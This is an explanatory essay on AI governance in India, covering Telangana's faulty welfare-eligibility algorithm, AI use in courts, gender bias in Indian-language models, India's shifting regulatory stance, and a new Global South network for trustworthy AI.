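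Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her rations this way. The system wrongly matched her late husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. The state had cancelled her card in 2016. It took four years to decide her application for a new one, then rejected it in 2021 because of the car. With a charity's help, she traced the car's real owner. Officials accepted that the algorithm was wrong but still refused her, saying her family earned too much, which the reporters found was also untrue. The card had entitled the household to up to 12 kilograms of rice at 1 rupee a kilogram, against about 40 rupees in the market. She was still waiting when the investigation was published in January 2024.

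Officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence. But according to the investigation, they often sided with it even after families proved their case, so having a person make the final decision was a weak safeguard.

It is harder to say how many families this happened to. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, but the system did not exist for the first two of those years, and many of the cancellations may have been correct. The activist S. Q. Masood went to court because the state had given cardholders no hearing. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered field checks of every card the state had cancelled under directives from 2016.

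The state received 491,899 requests for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or about 7.5 per cent. This rate covers only processed requests, so it does not support the reporters' conclusion that at least 7.5 per cent of the cards "were wrongfully rejected". The share among all cancelled cards could be lower, because people with a good claim were probably more likely to apply. It could also be higher, because some wronged families may never have heard of the process and the state was checking its own decisions. The figures also do not separate the algorithm's mistakes from other errors. If the rate held for the remaining requests, about 37,000 households in all would get their cards back. That would be a serious failure, even though it is a small share of the 1.86 million cancelled cards.

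Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, defended the system, saying that the old inspections depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He also said that departments had tested the system on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". The point about corruption deserves weight, because a villager who had to bribe an inspector was also losing food. But the state refused to release the source code, saying that Posidex had rights over it, and neither the state nor the company published data that would let anyone check the accuracy claim. Amnesty tried to audit the underlying software but had to give up because it could not get access.

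The state was still using the system to process new applications in January 2024, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug* reports that Telangana now has about 10.5 million ration cards covering 34 million people, but it is unclear from the total whether the wrongly excluded families are among them. Amnesty found that Haryana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka have built similar systems.

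Rich countries make such mistakes too. Aneja and colleagues' UNDP chapter mentions Telangana briefly, relying on the same journalists, and also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly collected A$746 million from 381,000 people. Australia later held a royal commission and repaid the money, whereas Bee still had no card despite a charity's help and a court order. This contrast supports Aneja's argument about weak institutions better than the suggestion that companies test on the Global South what they would never try at home.

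### Courts and chatbots

Aneja and four co-authors wrote *AI for Justice* (2026), a study of Indian courts by Digital Futures Lab and DAKSH, an Indian judicial reform group. UNDP commissioned the study. Over six months the researchers reviewed other countries' rules, visited courts and interviewed judges, court staff, technology companies and academics.

India's district and High Courts had almost 55 million pending cases in December 2025, which gives them a strong reason to want help. The most visible uses of AI are translation and transcription. In October 2025 the Kerala High Court told every court in the state to record witness statements with Adalat AI, a transcription tool. The researchers found that courts mostly adopt AI through pilot projects and publish little about vendors, data handling or testing. Projects often depend on one enthusiastic judge and may collapse when that judge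 retires or moves. Some judges and staff also use free chatbots on their own initiative, often without knowing that a chatbot can invent a precedent.

In the same month, the Press Information Bureau said AI was already supporting the courts through research, transcription and translation tools. Both accounts can be true, because a tool may save a clerk hours each week while nobody checks how often it gets a witness's testimony wrong. The study's main finding is that many courts could not tell whether AI was making them more efficient. It did not measure error rates or identify people harmed by faulty tools. The researchers propose that before adopting a tool, a court assess its own readiness, the risks of the particular use and the tool's quality, and then keep monitoring the results. They have tried this approach only internally, so it still needs testing in working courts.

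Digital Futures Lab's study of gender bias, *From Code to Consequence*, has a similar strength and limit, because interviews can reveal how bias enters a product but not how often users encounter it. Researchers spent a year on interviews, field visits and expert workshops about language models that work in Indian languages. They confined the study to women, while acknowledging that non-binary people may face worse problems. Aarushi Gupta, a research manager at the lab, looked at models in services for reproductive health and gender-based violence. In Rukhmabai's *When AI models reinforce gender disparities, women rewrite the algorithm*, she said that developers typically choose a base model such as GPT or Llama for its accuracy and cost, with little thought for the bias it already contains. A health chatbot that a small charity builds on such a model therefore inherits that bias.

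*Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024), a study of gender bias in Hindi, found that tests designed for English are hard to apply to Indian languages, and that people in its first field study disagreed about what counted as bias. One reviewer might object to a chatbot that tells a woman to discuss contraception with her mother-in-law, while another might call the advice realistic. A single score from a foreign laboratory would hide such disagreement. Gupta raised the difficulty of standard scoring rules again in June 2026, according to gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *gLOCAL'26 event proceedings* (2026).

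### What governments could gain

Despite these cases, Aneja does not want governments to avoid AI. She, Gupta and John devote much of their UNDP chapter to its possible benefits. Jugalbandi, an Indian chatbot, answers questions in the user's local language by searching government information that is mostly in English. A student can ask which scholarships are open to her and what documents she needs, without making several trips to a distant office. Kunji, another Indian chatbot, finds old policy documents for local officials, so that new officials don't have to start from nothing.

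Their most striking example is from Pingshan, a district of the Chinese city of Shenzhen. An AI system there sends each complaint to the responsible agency, sets a deadline and alerts senior officials if people keep reporting the same problem. This makes it harder for departments to pass a complaint around until the citizen gives up. But Aneja and colleagues warn that constant monitoring can make officials fearful. A system that records delays may punish an office that is slow because it has too few staff.

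They admit that their account is "partial and speculative". Most examples with evidence over time come from Singapore, South Korea and wealthy parts of China. These places have the data and skilled officials that poorer governments lack, so the benefits are least certain in poorer places, which need them most.

The authors set conditions for using AI in public services. Officials need enough technical knowledge to question a vendor's claims and to recognise when a simpler tool would do. They should test a system in isolation before using it on the public, then publish its errors, the complaints it provokes and how they responded. Funders should commit for several years, because investors who want fast growth encourage companies to "fail fast", and a failed welfare system can leave people without food. The authors also propose "people's councils", assemblies of citizens that would check the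 data and decide whether to use AI at all.

They underestimate how hard it is to meet one of their conditions, that governments insist on systems whose results people can understand and leave suppliers to work out how. The condition is reasonable for decisions about ration cards, where the state could tell a family which car it had found and in whose name. Nobody can yet explain as reliably why a large language model produced a particular answer, so a government that kept strictly to this condition might have to give up chatbots like Jugalbandi.

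## The rules and safety institutions she wants

Someone must have the power to require the testing and public error reporting that Aneja and her colleagues want from governments. In most countries that would be a legislature or a regulator, but for three years the Indian government mostly maintained that it did not need a law on AI. Aneja thinks the government's alternative to a law is inadequate. In 2026 she launched a network of research groups to do some of the checking that Indian law does not yet require.

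### Three years without an AI law

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI. But at about the same time, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published an outline for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) found that officials were divided. The ministry favoured a light touch. A member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council wanted "proactive regulatory intervention", and another official complained that the ministry was doing too little about the risks.

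In March 2024 the government suddenly issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. The advisory also told them to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. After sharp criticism, the government replaced it with one that did not require permission. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that another agency had been behind the original.

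Voting in a general election began the following month. Some of the AI content in that campaign deceived nobody. The DMK, then the ruling party in Tamil Nadu, showed supporters a synthetic video of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. A ban on synthetic video would have prohibited both this and a forged confession, so a regulator has to write rules about deceit and consent, which are harder to define than the technology.

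The ministry appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft a more settled policy, and released the non-binding AI Governance Guidelines that November. According to Law School Policy Review (2026), the guidelines are meant to promote the use of AI for inclusive development and competitiveness and to deal with its risks. They contain seven principles, recommendations under six headings, a timetable and practical advice for companies and regulators.

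### The techno-legal approach

The government's policy, which it calls "techno-legal", relies on existing law and technical safeguards built into systems instead of a dedicated AI law. *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, argued in January 2026 that law alone cannot govern the digital age. He wanted Indian-made technical tools whose results a court would accept as evidence. For example, a judge can order a website to remove a deepfake, but only after someone has found the recording and shown that it is fake, which a statute can't do.

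The other reason is economic. In March 2024 the government launched the India AI Mission, a five-year programme worth about $1.3 billion to build up computing power, models, data and skills. Many in the industry told Mohanty and Sahu that strict rules would prevent the mission from meeting its goals. Most of the civil society representatives they consulted also opposed a comprehensive law, at least for now. One scholar thought a single law would be too blunt for AI's many different uses.

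Existing law covers some of the harm. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists consumer protection, information technology and criminal law as possible grounds for action over deepfakes and automated fraud. The government also amended its rules for online platforms to cover AI-generated content. In *Regulating responsibly for an AI-mediated world* (2026), S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, defended the change by citing risks to personal dignity and social harmony.

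The courts have also acted. In the first two days of July 2026, the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts that targeted a member of parliament with deepfakes, and the Supreme Court threw out tribunal orders that relied on precedents an AI system had invented. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, adds that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had just proposed rules on how banks manage the risks of their models, including AI systems they buy from others. A bank regulator with inspectors may do more for someone refused a loan than a general AI law that has no inspectors to enforce it.

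But the old legal categories do not suit AI well. The main statute, the Information Technology Act, dates from 2000 and treats an online service as either a publisher or an intermediary that carries other people's content. A chatbot that composes its own answers is not clearly either one. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the definitions were "being stretched too thin".

The summary above Aneja's January 2026 essay describes a retreat from regulation in America and Europe and says that India's approach "falls noticeably short too". Her lab's work on public services points to the kind of gap that technical safeguards leave. In Telangana, better software might have matched fewer people to the wrong car, but it would not have given Bismillah Bee a hearing before the state cancelled her ration card, because a hearing is a legal right that somebody has to grant.

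Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) makes the legal objection more directly. It says India's framework lets an agency deploy a system first and answer questions later, because the agency has no duty to be transparent or to assess the system's effects in advance. Its examples include facial recognition at railway stations and software that predicts crime for the police. The objection is strongest for systems that people cannot refuse. Someone who finds the techno-legal approach inadequate need not support a single large AI law, because Parliament could impose such a duty on government agencies alone.

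During 2026 the government changed its mind about legislation. In June Vaishnaw said that India needed a new AI law because AI had made the world very different from 2000. Krishnan said existing laws had coped with the first problems but might not be enough as the risks changed (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for a techno-legal framework (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). He wanted it to focus on safety, but also said that industry must take primary responsibility for the risks (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). Two weeks later he repeated that the risks now justified a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

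By 6 December the consultation paper was late. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Officials mainly cited cyberattacks and deepfakes as reasons for the change. The Reserve Bank had already given banks until 30 June to report gaps in their defences against attacks using frontier AI. Alarm about powerful models seems to have helped bring a law closer in India, which complicates Aneja's claim that companies use fear of AI to keep regulators away. But a law aimed at cyberattacks and deepfakes could leave welfare algorithms unchanged.

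### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Aneja launched the network on 20 February 2026. Digital Futures Lab founded it with four partners: the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. She said at the launch that independent civil society groups work close to where people use AI, so they notice risks that are "invisible to lab-based evaluations".

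Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, gave the example of a farming app that gives women accurate advice in a male-sounding voice. Where violence against women is common and nobody consulted the community, she said, the voice can make an existing problem worse. A laboratory test that scored only the farming advice would miss this. Chair said something similar had happened with an earlier internet project.

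Local groups, by contrast, may find a serious harm but be unable to say whether it affects one user in ten or one in a million, which a health ministry needs to know. They also cannot make a company open its systems. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan envoy, said that colleagues who evaluate models do so from outside, and that researchers in the Global South lack the computing power to do this work. A public safety institute with legal powers could require companies to give access, but Aneja expects many countries to go without one for some time.

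According to Digital Watch's transcript, she announced five projects for the network's first year. One will build benchmarks for AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an Indian organisation that collects language data. Another will classify the ways AI harms women, so that people can report incidents to a common database. Without agreed categories, one group might record a fake nude image as harassment and another as fraud, and nobody could count the cases together.

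The network will also work with ITS Rio on better ways to evaluate AI, beginning with its effects on jobs in the Global South. Measuring those effects is harder than scoring a chatbot's answers, because a worker may lose a job for several reasons at once. In health care, researchers will study whether existing language models help clinicians. The remaining project is about procurement, or how governments buy goods and services.

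### Using government contracts to change products

Aneja called procurement "a really important lever" for countries in the Global South and said the network's tests and benchmarks must eventually influence public policy. If a state wanted a chatbot for pregnant women, its tender could require bidders to test the product on the phrases that women in each district use and to report how many emergencies it misses. The tender could also give an outside auditor access and let the state withhold payment if the results fall below an agreed standard.

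A company that wants the contract has to do this work before it can sell anything. Once it has paid for the work, it has a reason to offer the improved version to other states too. The government can require this without a new statute, which makes procurement attractive in India, where the AI law keeps being delayed.

Contracts could also prevent the kind of secrecy that surrounds Samagra Vedika. Before signing, Telangana could have secured the right to release the source code. An activist who spoke to Mohanty and Sahu in 2024 thought the government's own use of AI needed the most urgent attention, and asked for a review of its purchasing rules.

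Even in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, only 39 per cent of members require a risk assessment before public-sector AI is deployed, though 83 per cent have bodies that oversee it. Boechat (2026) gives these figures in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, an article on a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI. Much like Aneja's network, the panel advises governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services.

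Procurement has limits, however. It doesn't cover a judge who uses a free chatbot, because there is no tender. A small country may have to accept a large vendor's standard contract, and officials who cannot interpret a test will probably believe what the vendor tells them about it. India is a big enough customer to bargain, unlike many of the countries the network wants to help.

### Thousands of languages and too many networks

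Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, raised the problem of scale at the launch. She praised Samiksha, a project in which Microsoft Research, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with communities to design tests for particular uses of AI. Microsoft would like to do the same for thousands of languages and "probably millions of different cultural settings". It would also have to repeat the tests, because a model's behaviour can change after release.

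Chair's organisation works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. Even one language can present several separate problems, since people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak Swahili very differently. Testing 50 languages for ten uses each would take 500 evaluations, and a new version of the model could make them all outdated.

The smaller, specialised systems that Aneja prefers would require more testing, because each needs its own tests. Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's technology office said at the launch that moving to such systems makes safety harder to define and more dependent on evidence from the field. Digital Futures Lab has since held a workshop on the risks of "small AI". The network will have to choose which systems to test first, and it would make sense to start with those whose mistakes could kill someone or cost a family its income.

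Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, worried about the number of new networks. He listed one in Africa, one in China and one at the United Nations. He asked how many of them a funder such as the Gates Foundation would want to support. He suggested that the networks coordinate and take on problems that no country can solve alone.

The network does overlap with other groups. The Global Center on AI Governance, one of its founders, also has an African hub on AI safety. The Global South Alliance, a group of 13 digital rights organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America, has existed since 2022. One of the Alliance's founders also complained, in Data Privacy Brasil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting*, that the New Delhi summit left civil society at the margins. Aneja holds a similar view, so the two networks may compete for funding to make similar arguments.

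Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant raised the lack of any penalty for unsafe products, a problem that better coordination would not solve. He added that courts, campaigners and regulators in rich countries help companies learn from failures quickly, but in much of the Global South this feedback comes late or not at all. The network can speed up the feedback by publishing what goes wrong, but it cannot fine anyone, so a penalty would have to come from a contract or a law.

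### The United Nations and the 2027 report

The network has made a submission to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all 193 member states that opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (allAfrica, 2026). Digital Futures Lab's newsletter, *Issue #32* (2026), summarises the submission as four requests: safety infrastructure suited to local conditions, evaluators who do not depend on companies' reports about themselves, a place in the discussions for civil society and grassroots groups, and more attention to environmental harm and the concentration of power.

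These are directions more than rules, and the summary does not specify who should pay for the evaluators or what access they should have. The Global South Alliance addressed the same forum with another coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum. In their *Joint statement* (2026), they asked for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights and environmental limits.

At the network's launch, Thigo suggested a Global South AI safety report that would define safety broadly. By May the network had announced one, and it hopes to publish the first edition before the Swiss summit in June 2027. The report will examine how people in the Global South build and use AI, what harms result and where existing safety frameworks don't cover them. Its co-chairs are Kalika Bali, a language technology researcher who spent many years at Microsoft Research India, and Vukosi Marivate, a South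 African computer scientist.

### Working with Microsoft and the government

In January 2026 Aneja wrote that corporate influence had helped to stall regulation. A month later Crampton, a Microsoft executive, spoke on stage at the launch of Aneja's network. The network's partners on the language benchmarks had already worked with Microsoft. Crampton promised that Microsoft would keep its summit commitments and mentioned its plan to invest $50 billion in infrastructure across the Global South by the end of the decade, but she did not offer the network money at the launch. Nobody asked Aneja how Microsoft's part in the event fitted with her criticism, and she did not bring it up.

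A group that refuses to deal with technology companies will learn less about their products, because the companies hold the usage data and control access to the models. Aneja said she wants the network to show these companies what their tools do in the real world. She can talk to Microsoft for this purpose and still want regulators to restrain it.

The network's ties to the Indian government are closer. Abhishek Singh of the India AI Mission said his team had discussed the idea with Aneja for months, and promised "all necessary support". Aneja thanked him and said India's AI Safety Institute would join the network's steering committee. Singh also said the government's main goal is to spread the use of AI, with safety as a condition.

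That aim is reasonable for a government but awkward for a partner in evaluation, because Indian ministries and states buy many of the systems that the network may need to criticise. The network asks the UN for evaluators who are independent of industry. It will need to be just as independent of the India AI Mission if one of its studies finds that a health tool the government has promoted does not work.
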